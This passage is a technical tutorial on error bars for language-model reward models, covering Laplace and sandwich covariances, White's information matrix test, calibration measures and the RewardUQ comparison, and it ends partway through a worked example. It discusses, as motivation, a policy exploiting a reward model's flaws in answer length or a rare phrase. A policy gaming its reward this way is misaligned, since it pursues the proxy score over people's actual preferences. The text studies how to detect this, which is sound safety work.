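Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices that developers add to a network's frozen weight matrices. Adapters of rank 8 on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers have 4.2 million parameters, and a posterior over them covers changes throughout the network. The full matrix A is too large to store, so it is usually replaced by a Kronecker-factored approximation, which stores two smaller matrices for each adapter matrix, one describing its inputs and one describing the gradients at its outputs. In this example, the stored matrices take about 8.6 GB. The approximation ignores correlations between different adapter matrices and assumes that inputs and gradients are independent.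 The sandwich also needs the individual gradients, and reading 710 GB of them for each batch of answers is practical for an audit but slow inside a training loop.

A subspace is a compromise between the two. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write the weights as θ̂ + Px, where x has 200 entries and the columns of P are the main directions in which the weights moved during early training. Random directions worked about as well once there were enough of them. The reward models were for simulated robots and had two hidden layers of 64 units. With 60 comparisons, the subspace method predicted preferences at least as well as Laplace, dropout and ensembles, and trained about five times faster than a five-member ensemble.

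Zhou and Biyik updated a normal posterior one comparison at a time and did not compute a sandwich. One could add it by replacing z_i with Pᵀz_i, which makes every matrix in the procedure 200 × 200. They say it is unclear whether their approach will work for the largest reward models. One obstacle is the size of P, which would take 5.6 TB to store for 7 billion weights, though only 3.4 GB for the 4.2 million adapter parameters. The posterior also assigns no uncertainty to weight changes outside the subspace.

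### What the curvature shortcuts estimate

The sum in step 3 is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. For the Bradley-Terry loss it equals M times the Fisher information F, evaluated on the training pairs. It never has negative eigenvalues, which is why most software uses it instead of the exact second derivative.

The shortcut leaves out the term that separates H from F. With a linear last layer that term is zero, so the shortcut introduces no error. With adapters or a subspace, misspecification generally makes the term non-zero, and the shortcut then produces F⁻¹JF⁻¹/M, which can differ from the true sampling covariance. Nava and Sigrist (2026) make the same distinction for a different loss in *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*. They prove that a Laplace approximation can use the Fisher information when the model is correct, but needs the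 curvature of the expected loss when the model is wrong.

A developer can check whether the omitted term matters for a given answer by comparing vᵀHv with vᵀFv, where v = A⁻¹g. Automatic differentiation can multiply the exact second derivative H by v without storing the matrix, so the check takes only a few extra passes over the comparisons. If the two values are close, the term has little effect in the direction that matters most for that answer.

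Another shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", averages the squared gradients with the labels that annotators actually gave:

(1/M) Σ (p_i − t_i)² z_i z_iᵀ.

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is an estimate of J. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that the true Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, and finds the empirical version considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, and that the conditions under which it approaches the Fisher information are unlikely to hold in practice.

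Their warning is about optimisation, but replacing H with the empirical Fisher J can also distort the error bars, even though J is the correct middle matrix for the sandwich. Suppose the model gives every training pair a 90% probability where the true rate is 75%. J is then 2.33 times F, so the standard deviation should be 53% larger than the plain Laplace one. Inverting J instead divides the variance by 2.33, which makes the standard deviation 35% smaller than the plain one and less than half what it should be.

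### Known faults of Laplace in deep networks

A common complaint about Laplace posteriors is that they underfit. Running the network with weights drawn from the posterior often gives much worse predictions than the fitted network, because the normal distribution extends to weights where the loss is no longer close to quadratic. Linearising the network avoids this because the matrix A is exactly the curvature of the linearised model's loss plus the prior precision, so the posterior and the predictions belong to the same model. The linearisation is still accurate only for small changes in the weights, so a wide error bar is better read as a sign of large uncertainty than as a precise estimate of it.

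Sampled predictions also depend on how the network is parameterised. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every reward unchanged but changes the predictions from a sampled Laplace posterior. With a linearised network and the Gauss-Newton matrix, only the prior causes this dependence, since a standard deviation of 1 on each weight implies a different spread of rewards after the rescaling. It helps to choose the prior by its effect on rewards, for example by deciding how large a reward difference between two typical answers is plausible before seeing any comparisons.

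A single normal distribution covers only one solution, but retraining the same network can lead to a different solution that fits the comparisons equally well. One remedy is to train several networks and compute a Laplace posterior for each. The total variance of a reward difference is then the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their estimates. A last layer on fixed features does not have this problem, because its loss has a single minimum with a prior.

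The curvature is also often singular, meaning that some changes in the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The Gauss-Newton matrix is always singular if there are more parameters than comparisons. Even for a small last layer, the curvature is singular if some feature never differs between the two answers in a pair. Adding the prior precision makes the matrix invertible, but it affects the plain and sandwich error bars very differently.

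### Directions without comparisons

Suppose a reward model has one feature for a particular phrase, and people are indifferent to the phrase. The prior on the feature's coefficient has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each comparison that involves the phrase, one answer contains it and the other does not. The table gives the standard deviation of the coefficient when the model's probabilities are correct.

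| Comparisons with the phrase | Plain Laplace | Sandwich | Sandwich with Λ added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With no comparisons, the sandwich standard deviation is zero. This is correct as a sampling standard deviation, because the fitted coefficient stays at its prior mean whichever batch of comparisons annotators label. But it is useless as a warning, because a policy that has learned to use the phrase gives answers for which the error bar should be wide.

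The problem comes from adding the prior to A but not to B. *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (Tamano and Tomo, 2025) shows that this rule is right when the target is the parameter that minimising the penalised loss would give with unlimited data. That target already includes the pull towards the prior mean, so the pull does not count as an error.

For an alarm it should count. The prior shifts the fitted parameters by about A⁻¹Λ times the distance between θ* and the prior mean. If the prior describes that distance correctly, the shift has covariance A⁻¹ΛA⁻¹, and the total becomes

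A⁻¹(B + Λ)A⁻¹.

This equals the plain Laplace covariance when the model's probabilities are right, and it returns to the prior's width where there are no comparisons. But someone has to choose that width. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the first row would be 10 for both the plain posterior and the adjusted sandwich, and the training comparisons could not show which width was better.

### Several comparisons from one annotator or prompt

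The formula for J assumes that comparisons are independent, but in preference data they rarely are. One annotator may label hundreds of pairs, and a single ranking of four answers to a prompt produces six comparisons.

In the citation example, 100 comparisons with 75 picks for the cited source gave a coefficient of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose 20 annotators labelled five pairs each, and 15 always picked the cited source while five never did. The fitted coefficient is the same. Each gradient is −0.25 for a pick and 0.75 otherwise, so the cluster sums are −1.25 for 15 annotators and 3.75 for the other five. The sum of their squares, B, is 93.75, compared with 18.75 when the comparisons are treated as independent. The standard deviation rises to 0.52, the same as 20 independent comparisons would have given.

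Step 4 therefore sums gradients within each cluster before squaring. If both annotators and prompts repeat, one can compute B once with annotators as clusters and once with prompts as clusters, add the two matrices, and subtract the B computed with each annotator-prompt combination as a cluster. Without the subtraction, the terms common to both matrices would be counted twice.

Liu, Lu and Sun take a different approach and put annotator differences into the model. They multiply the reward difference by a scale that depends on the annotator's characteristics:

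P(y beats y′) = σ(s(x)[r(y) − r(y′)]),

where x records facts such as age, education and experience with language models. An annotator with a large positive s(x) follows the shared reward closely, one with s(x) near zero chooses almost at random, and a negative value means that the annotator tends to pick the worse answer. Because the loss has no single easy minimum in both sets of parameters together, the method alternates between a gradient step for the reward and one for the scale. It then computes the covariance of the reward parameters from the Fisher information, with an adjustment that widens it because the scale is also an estimate.

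In simulations where this model was true, nominal 95% intervals for individual rewards contained the true value between 91.7% and 95.3% of the time. Real annotators may differ in ways the model excludes. It has one reward for everybody, so it can describe people who are careless or contrary, but not one group that values brevity and another that values warmth. Its covariance is an inverse Fisher matrix, which does not correct for a wrong assumption about the form of s(x).

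The method also treats comparisons as independent. Liu, Lu and Sun drew their 42,306 comparisons from a data set with 1,500 annotators, about 28 per person, and constructed the pairs from scores that each person gave to several answers. Their interval for the effect of being aged 35 to 44 runs from 0.183 to 0.192. An annotator's age is the same in all of that person's comparisons, so any correlation among that person's gradients has its full effect on this estimate. Even a within-person correlation of 0.1 would make the standard deviation 1.9 times as large. They could account for this by adding a clustered sandwich to their model.

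Their test for whether one answer beats another also shows why step 6 subtracts the two gradients before computing a variance. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers come from different language models. But the same fitted parameters produce both rewards, so their errors are correlated. For example, if two answers have features (3, 1) and (3, 0), and the parameters have independent errors of variance 0.01, adding the variances gives a standard deviation of 0.44 for the reward difference. The correct value is 0.10, because the shared feature cancels in the subtraction. In their two printed examples, a film review and a cocktail recipe, the intervals have almost identical half-widths of 1.16, as one would expect if most of both variances came from a component common to all answers.

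### Resampling instead of matrix algebra

The bootstrap estimates sampling variation directly by repeatedly drawing M comparisons with replacement and refitting the model. This is practical for a last layer, but few developers could retrain a whole reward model 200 times.

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, replace each refit with one approximate step. If w_i is the number of times that comparison i appears in a resample, the refitted parameters are close to

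θ̂ − A⁻¹ Σ (w_i − 1) × gradient_i.

With many resamples, the variance of a prediction approaches the sandwich variance. Schulam and Saria also show that the sandwich variance is a sum over training examples of the squared error on each example multiplied by a measure of its similarity to the new input. A prediction is therefore uncertain if the model fits similar training examples badly. The plain Laplace variance depends on how much similar data there is, but not on how well the model fits it.

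They tested the method on eight regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. The last column shows a simpler method that takes a single gradient step on each resample and uses no curvature.

| Data set | Resampling with curvature | Plain Laplace | Resampling without curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
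| Housing | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.55 |
| Concrete | 3.36 | 4.09 | 3.40 |
| Energy | 2.27 | 3.66 | 2.32 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.32 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.33 | −2.74 | −3.01 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.90 |
| Wine | 1.01 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Yacht | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.99 |

Resampling with curvature beat plain Laplace on every data set and was better at flagging large errors on most of them. This is the most direct comparison of the two covariances in neural networks, but it may not carry over to reward models because the networks used a squared-error loss, whose curvature implies a fixed noise level. If that level is wrong, plain Laplace is too wide or too narrow everywhere, and a single rescaling would fix much of the problem. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this source of error because it has no separate noise level.

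The test may also have favoured resampling because the test inputs came from the same source as the training data. Schulam and Saria added enough to the diagonal of the curvature to bring its smallest eigenvalue up to 1. Plain Laplace then assigns a large variance in directions with little data, while the sandwich assigns almost none. The test inputs seldom depend on those directions, so Laplace's extra variance only hurts its score. A policy under optimisation may well move along them, which makes the sandwich's small variance there risky in an alarm. Resampling without curvature also did nearly as well, so the gain over Laplace is not strong evidence for the exact form of the sandwich.

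Another method, the infinitesimal jackknife, starts from posterior draws and measures how much an estimate would change if one comparison counted slightly more. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) computes this influence as M times the covariance, across draws, between the comparison's log-likelihood and the quantity of interest, which here would be a reward difference. The standard error is the standard deviation of the influences divided by √M. For clustered data, one first adds the log-likelihoods within each cluster. Luo and Ji estimate that a bootstrap with 200 refits takes about 60 times as much computation. They tested the jackknife on small statistical models with heavy-tailed data, where the ordinary posterior was much too narrow and the jackknife stayed close to the bootstrap.

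Estimating the covariances of a large model takes many draws. When the model is close to correct, random error in the estimated covariances inflates the variance by a factor of about 1 + d/T, where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of draws. With 2,048 parameters and 2,000 draws, the variance would be about twice as large as it should be. Restricting the estimate to a 200-dimensional subspace and using 10,000 draws would reduce the inflation to about 2%.

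Bagging averages the posteriors from many resampled data sets. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, describe the result when each resample has c × M comparisons. The covariance approaches

(plain covariance + sandwich covariance)/c.

With c = 1 and a correct model, this is twice the right variance, so the error bars are 41% too wide. Setting c = 2 corrects that case, but under misspecification the right c depends on how far the two covariances differ. Another option is to use only the spread of the posteriors' centres, which at c = 1 is the ordinary bootstrap. Fan and colleagues replace each posterior with a quick approximation that treats the parameters as independent, and they prove that the bagged result still recovers the correlations in the sandwich covariance. They applied this method to neural networks, but it requires a separate fit for every resample.

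The open-faced sandwich adjustment is useful when later software expects posterior samples. It takes each draw θ from the ordinary posterior and moves it to

θ̂ + C^½A^½(θ − θ̂),

which gives the draws covariance C. In one dimension this multiplies each draw's distance from the centre by the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the mixed citation data, it stretches the draws by 6%. The covariance of the original draws can stand in for A⁻¹, so no separate inversion is necessary, though again the draws must far outnumber the parameters.

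Tamano and Tomo also explain why the common practice of scaling a posterior with a single temperature can't replace the sandwich correction. A temperature multiplies the whole covariance by one number, which matches the sandwich only if J is proportional to H. A reward model may well be overconfident about length and underconfident about tone, and a single temperature can't correct both.

### Too few comparisons

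Sandwich estimates tend to be too small when data are scarce. The parameters are fitted to the training labels, so the errors p_i − t_i are smaller on the training comparisons than they would be on new ones, which makes B too small. To a first approximation, B is too small by a fraction d/M on average, which is 6% with 2,048 features and 34,000 comparisons, and 41% with 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons. If a flexible network fits every training label almost perfectly, its errors and its sandwich covariance are both near zero.

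One correction divides each error by √(1 − h_i), where h_i = p_i(1 − p_i)z_iᵀA⁻¹z_i measures how strongly comparison i influences its own fit. This is not enough for a network that has nearly memorised its labels. It is safer to split the comparisons into parts, fit the model without each part in turn, and compute the gradients for B on the part left out.

The total number of comparisons can also overstate how much data supports the covariance estimate. Imbens and Kolesár (2016), in *Robust Standard Errors in Small Samples*, simulated samples of 30 observations with only three in one of the two groups being compared. In the hardest case, a nominal 95% interval from the usual sandwich formula contained the true difference only 77% of the time. Removing the bias in the variance estimate raised this to 82%. The rest of the shortfall came from using a normal distribution when the variance estimate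 was so noisy. The appropriate t-distribution had about two degrees of freedom, which widened the interval from 1.96 to 4.11 standard errors on each side.

Imbens and Kolesár found that such problems can persist with 50 observations or 50 clusters if the inputs are skewed, as the features of answers often are. If a reward model has 40,000 comparisons but only three in which one answer contains a certain phrase, the sandwich error bar for that phrase is about as reliable as one from a sample of three. Imbens and Kolesár recommend routinely computing the adjusted degrees of freedom, because a value far below the sample size reveals the problem. For a reward model, this calculation must be repeated for each answer, since two equal scores can depend on very different numbers of comparisons.

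## Checking the model and its error bars before optimisation

A developer can run two checks on a reward model and its error bars before optimising anything, because both need only preference data like the training data. The first compares the gradient variance J with the loss curvature H. The second compares the model's preference probabilities with annotators' choices on held-out pairs.

Both checks concern calibration, a word that has three meanings here.

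- Calibrated probabilities: when the model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, annotators pick it 80% of the time.
- Coverage of the best-fitting reward: across repeated batches of comparisons, 95% intervals contain the best-fitting reward 95% of the time.
- Coverage of true preference: 95% intervals contain the true reward of a policy's answers 95% of the time.

The table shows how these come apart in two versions of the citation example, each with 10,000 comparisons.

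| | One-source pairs only | Half one-source, half three-source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference for the cited answer (actual: 75%) | 75% | 61% and 80% |
| Plain 95% intervals that contain the best-fitting reward of a ten-source answer | 95% | 94% |
| Plain 95% intervals that contain its true reward | 0% | 0% |

### White's information matrix test

J equals H if the model's probabilities are right on every training pair. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) used this equality to test for misspecification. The null hypothesis is that every entry of J − H is zero. Both matrices are symmetric, so a model with d parameters has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries to test.

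With a linear reward head, each comparison contributes

[(t − p)² − p(1 − p)]zzᵀ = (t − p)(1 − 2p)zzᵀ

to the estimate of J − H, where z is the difference between the two answers' features. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2024), in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, derive the left-hand side for logit models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry. The two sides are equal because t is either 0 or 1. The right-hand side is easier to interpret: the test checks whether the model's errors, t − p, are correlated with products of features multiplied by 1 − 2p.

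The test statistic is

W = M m̄ᵀV⁻¹m̄,

where m̄ lists the distinct entries of the average contribution. V is the covariance of those entries for a single comparison, adjusted because the same comparisons determined the fitted parameters. If the model is right and M is large, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

The citation model has one parameter and therefore one entry, so the 5% critical value is 3.84. In the mixed data, misfit adds about 4.7 to W for every 100 comparisons. The test would detect this misfit in about 60% of samples of 100 comparisons and more than 90% of samples of 300.

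Amengual and colleagues, following the econometrician Andrew Chesher, also interpret the statistic as a test for differences in taste. If the weights annotators give a feature vary around a shared average, the proportion who pick the favoured answer is closer to one half than the average weight implies, especially when the two answers differ greatly in that feature. The model is overconfident on those pairs, which raises J above H unless the fit can compensate elsewhere.

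### Too many entries to test

The number of entries grows quickly with the number of parameters. A subspace with 200 parameters has 20,100 entries, a last layer with 512 features has 131,328, and one with 2,048 features has about 2.1 million. Davidson and MacKinnon (1987) point out in *Testing for Consistency Using Artificial Regressions* that the full test requires at least as many observations as entries. With 42,306 comparisons, the limit is about 290 features.

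The usual form of the test is unreliable even for very small models. Davidson and MacKinnon simulated a correctly specified probit model with four parameters, which is similar to a logit model. The test should have rejected the model 5% of the time, but it did so over 98% of the time with 100 observations and over 50% with 1,600.

Amengual and colleagues found the same problem in logit models and compared two remedies. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected a correct two-outcome model. Each test used about two thirds of the sample, because the simulated choices had three possible outcomes and each test compared only two.

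| Sample size | V from the data, 2 coefficients | V from the data, 3 coefficients | V from the model, 3 coefficients | V from the model with bootstrap, 3 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 55% | 71% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 34% | 51% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 26% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

The usual test estimates V by averaging products of the observed entries, which gives a very noisy estimate. The first remedy is to calculate V from the model's own probabilities. For one feature and a given pair, the variance of the entry is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²z⁴ before the adjustment for fitting. With this remedy, the 5% test rejects at nearly the right rate, but a 1% test still rejects about twice as often as it should.

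*Bootstrap-Based Critical-Values for the Information Matrix Test* (Horowitz, 1994) proposed the second remedy, which replaces the chi-squared critical value with one obtained by simulation. The developer draws new labels from the fitted model's probabilities, refits the model and recomputes W. Repeating this gives the distribution of W for a correct model of the same size. Amengual and colleagues used 99 repetitions, which is feasible for a linear head.

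Testing fewer entries of the two matrices also helps. *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016) describes a family of tests that compare only chosen functions of the matrices. In its logistic regression simulations, tests with fewer degrees of freedom had more accurate rejection rates and more power.

For a reward model, a natural choice is the difference between the sandwich and plain variances of one answer's reward. With v = A⁻¹g as before and a weak prior, the estimate of that difference is

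Σ (t_i − p_i)(1 − 2p_i)(vᵀz_i)².

The test of whether this sum is zero has one degree of freedom, however many features the model has. The bootstrap is still worth using because J shrinks in small samples, which could otherwise be mistaken for misfit, and refitting to simulated labels reproduces that shrinkage.

### Whether a gap is a warning or a correction

Social scientists usually call sandwich standard errors "robust" and the plain ones "classical". King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, found that 66% of regression articles in the *American Political Science Review* from 2009 to 2012 reported robust errors. They argue that many researchers use robust errors automatically and overlook what it means when they differ from the classical ones. If the two differ, part of the model is wrong, and readers have little reason to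 trust the parts that nobody has tested.

King and Roberts's main example is a regression that predicts a party's share of the vote. If the noise varies between districts, the coefficients can still be unbiased, and robust standard errors give them the right uncertainty. But the predicted probability that the party wins depends on the whole noise distribution, so it can be badly wrong. In one simulation, they left a squared term out of a regression, and the gap between the robust and classical standard errors grew with the size of the missing effect. They advise researchers to keep computing robust standard errors, but to treat a gap as one of the "bright red flags" for misspecification and revise the model until the gap closes.

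Aronow (2016), in *A Note on "How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems"*, accepts this argument for models that specify the full distribution of the outcome. But many regressions don't specify it. A researcher may assume that the average outcome is linear in some variable and assume nothing about the noise. A gap then shows only that the noise lacks a property the researcher never assumed.

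Aronow simulates 1,000 observations in two groups, one of 200 with noise variance 8 and one of 800 with noise variance 2. The linear model for the two averages is exactly right. The true standard error of the difference between them is 0.206, and the robust estimate averages 0.206, but the classical one averages only 0.141. Aronow also warns that revising a model until it passes a test, then reporting its error bars as if the model had been chosen in advance, makes the results look more certain than they are.

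King and Roberts are right about the Bradley-Terry model when labels are independent. The model has no separate noise variance to leave unspecified, so the true J and H can differ only if it gives wrong probabilities on some training pairs. Similarly, Davidson and MacKinnon point out that least squares can still converge to the right coefficients when noise is unequal, but binary-choice models generally do not when their distributional assumptions are wrong.

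A developer who finds a gap should therefore repair the model as well as switch to the sandwich covariance. The switch gives error bars of the right width around θ*, but the gap shows that the model at θ* misrepresents preferences even on familiar pairs. Possible repairs include adding a missing feature, changing the link function or adding a term for differences between annotators. The developer can avoid the problem that Aronow describes by choosing the repair on one set of comparisons and testing it on another.

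When annotators each label several pairs, the clustered J can differ from H even if the model's probabilities are correct. In the earlier example, where 20 annotators each labelled five pairs and the model's probability of 75% is correct, the clustered J is five times H, while the unclustered J equals H. Computing both versions of J therefore helps to distinguish wrong probabilities from correlated labels. King and Roberts also extend their test to clustered data.

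The size of a gap matters more than its statistical significance. W grows in proportion to M, so with 40,000 comparisons even a trivial misfit can be significant. King and Roberts prefer to compare the standard errors directly, on the scale of the quantity being estimated. For a reward model, that means comparing the plain and sandwich error bars of the answers that matter. Noise-free gold labels will nearly always produce a gap, but one cannot tell from it whether the proxy is safe to optimise.

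### Why the absence of a gap is weak evidence

The test often fails to detect a misspecified model. Amengual and colleagues simulated misspecified logit models and used bootstrap critical values. With samples of 2,000 and at the 5% level, the two-outcome tests detected a wrong functional form only 16% to 32% of the time, and a population split into two equal groups with different coefficients 24% to 89% of the time.

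Even with a larger sample, the test can easily miss errors on pairs that the model scores about equally. These errors hardly affect J, as in the earlier example of circular preferences.

Amengual and colleagues note that the test is impossible when a model has enough parameters to match the observed frequency in every group of identical inputs. This is true of the citation model if all its training pairs compare an answer that has one source with an answer that has none. The fitted probability then equals the fraction of annotators who picked the sourced answer, so the estimated gap is exactly zero whatever that fraction is. The test therefore cannot detect that the model greatly overvalues a ten-source answer.

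### Calibration on held-out comparisons

The second check uses comparisons that played no part in fitting. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer groups pairs by predicted probability, for example into ten bins, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|.

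Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Since the order of two answers is arbitrary, each pair should enter the calculation twice, once in each order. In the mixed citation data, the predictions are 14 percentage points too low for one-source pairs and 5 too high for three-source pairs, so the ECE is 0.09. In the data with only one-source pairs, it is zero.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. One that gives every pair a probability of 50% has an ECE of exactly zero when each pair enters in both orders. Errors can also cancel within a bin but still make J differ from H, as explained earlier, so the information matrix test can detect some faults that the ECE misses.

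One can also test the calibration of error bars. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives each answer a lower and an upper reward, r − βu and r + βu, where u is the method's standard deviation and β is a chosen multiple. The upper bound on the probability that y beats y′ is then

σ(upper reward of y − lower reward of y′).

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) groups pairs by this upper bound and counts only violations:

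EBCE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × max(observed frequency in bin b − average upper bound in bin b, 0).

With each pair entered in both orders, lower bounds give the same number.

The EBCE compares the bounds with actual preferences on the test pairs. It doesn't test whether the bounds contain the best-fitting reward. In the mixed citation data, bounds of two plain standard deviations on each side have an EBCE of 0.022 with 100 comparisons and 0.042 with 10,000. The error rises because more data narrow the bounds around a value that is wrong for both kinds of pair. The EBCE is therefore a useful check for approximation error, but only on pairs like those in the test set. It also doesn't penalise width, so bounds from 0% to 100% always score perfectly.

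### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* is a broad test of error bars for reward models. It compares four methods.

| Method | Source of the error bar | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior for one linear layer on frozen features | 32B |
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of 20 small networks on frozen features | 32B |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head | 4B |
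| Dropout | Spread over 20 random masks in a policy trained directly on comparisons | 4B |

The researchers started from either general Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) or Skywork reward models (0.6 to 8 billion), which are versions of Qwen 3 already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained each method on the UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000) preference data sets. They chose settings using 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons and measured final performance on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

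To rank the methods, they called a prediction confident if the two answers' reward intervals did not overlap. With a for accuracy, C for the share of pairs that were confident and right, and E for the share that were confident and wrong, the score is

C/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − E/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

A model with 80% accuracy, C = 50% and E = 5% scores 0.46.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but lower than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adapt the network itself. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to the larger models being overconfident.

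Calibration differed less between methods. The ECE was typically below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04, although the EBCE of the ensemble of heads rose sharply with the general 32-billion-parameter model. Predictions from smaller models clustered around 50%, and the more confident predictions were slightly too extreme. An ECE just under 0.10 is a weak standard, since the mixed citation model would meet it.

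The ranking also depends heavily on accuracy. If every error bar had zero width, all predictions would be confident, and the score would be 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%. A more accurate model with zero-width error bars can therefore beat a less accurate model with informative ones. The advantage of the Skywork models is good evidence for starting from a reward model, but weaker evidence that their error bars are better.

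The success of the Bayesian linear head is not direct support for a Laplace posterior based on H. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work on choosing which pairs to label and leaves the weights p(1 − p) out of the curvature. The matrix is then

Σ z_i z_iᵀ + λI,

where λ is the prior precision and I is the identity matrix. A pair with a predicted probability of 99% now counts as much as an evenly matched pair, although its proper weight is 0.01 rather than 0.25. Because the weight never exceeds 0.25, the resulting standard deviation is at most half the plain Laplace one wherever the data outweigh the prior. *RewardUQ* also sets β to 0.5 for this method, compared with 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout. The reward bounds are then at most a quarter of a Laplace standard deviation from the estimate, and an interval that narrow would contain a normally distributed error only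 about 20% of the time.

Another choice has the opposite effect. The probability bounds add the two answers' uncertainties as if their errors always had opposite signs. In the earlier example of two answers that share a feature, this gives a standard deviation of 0.62 for the difference, when the correct value is 0.10. The EBCE reflects the combined effect of these choices, so a low value does not show that either the plain posterior or the sandwich would cover the best-fitting reward.

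*RewardUQ* avoided optimising a policy against any of its reward models in order to separate the quality of the error bars from the complications of policy training. RewardBench is a harder test than an ordinary held-out sample because it differs from the training data, but its answers did not come from a policy that had learned to exploit these models.

### Good probabilities with poor error bars

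In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that calibrated probabilities do not guarantee informative error bars. They trained ensembles of small reward models, mostly with 417 million parameters, on human comparisons of summaries. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons at double weight. The predicted preference probabilities were well calibrated. But when Gleave and Irving used disagreement between members to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

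To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and used its probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, then compared each ensemble's variance on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so the variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

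The low correlation is weaker evidence against those ensembles than it seems, because each error is a single random draw and even a perfect standard deviation predicts its size only loosely. If most of the correct standard deviations are within a factor of 1.5 of the middle value, the best possible rank correlation is around 0.4. The failure to improve on random labelling is stronger evidence, although it comes from one task.

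Later results are more encouraging but inconclusive. Cercola and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing which pairs to label, but, as noted earlier, this is weak evidence about their error bars. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty from ten reward heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The heads share a partly trained network, so Gleave and Irving's concern about similar ensemble members still applies. *RewardUQ* found that the Bayesian linear head, which uses no ensemble, often matched or beat ensembles, and that the shared starting model had a large effect on every method with frozen features.

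### Testing coverage by splitting the data

Neither a low ECE nor a small gap between J and H directly tests whether the chosen error bars cover the best-fitting reward. A developer can do that by splitting the training comparisons at random into two halves and fitting the last layer to each. For any answer, the two fitted rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂, measured from the same reference answer, estimate the same best-fitting reward. If v₁ and v₂ are their estimated variances, the average over many splits of

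(r̂₁ − r̂₂)²/(v₁ + v₂)

should be close to 1. A value of 4 would mean that the error bars are half as wide as they should be. If annotators labelled many pairs each, all of one annotator's comparisons should go into the same half. The test leaves out any uncertainty in the features themselves, because both halves use the same ones.

This check works even for answers unlike any that annotators have seen, because the best-fitting reward depends only on the training comparisons. For the same reason, it cannot test whether the error bars cover the true preference, which requires new judgements of the policy's own answers. In the citation example with 10,000 one-source pairs, models fitted to the two halves of the data would both score a ten-source answer at about 11.0, although the true value is 1.1. Their scores would typically differ by about 0.5, consistent with their error bars.

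## A worked example: long answers and a rare phrase

The three small calculations below show how a split-half check can pass while a score is badly wrong, and how the sandwich correction can widen or narrow an error bar. Their utilities and label counts are invented to keep the arithmetic short, so they don't show how often real reward models behave this way. In the first, a policy exploits answer length, which differs in every training comparison. In the other two, it exploits a phrase that appears in 20 of 10,000 comparisons.

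### Length, a common feature with the wrong shape

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as θ × length, where length is the number of paragraphs beyond a minimal answer. People's true utility is 0, 1, 1.2 and −1 at lengths 0, 1, 2 and 4, so one extra paragraph helps, a second adds little, and four make the answer worse than the minimal one. Each of the 10,000 comparisons pairs an answer of length 0 with one of length 1 or 2, chosen with equal probability. Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true utilities, so they prefer length 1 to length 0 with probability σ(1) = 73.1%, and length 2 to length 0 with probability σ(1.2) = 76.9%.

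The best-fitting parameter makes the average slope of the loss zero:

½ × [σ(θ) − 0.731] + ½ × 2 × [σ(2θ) − 0.769] = 0.

The solution is θ* = 0.695. The model then predicts 66.7% for the first kind of pair, which is too low, and 80.1% for the second, which is too high. The loss curvature and gradient variance are

H = ½ × 0.2221 + ½ × 4 × 0.1597 = 0.430,

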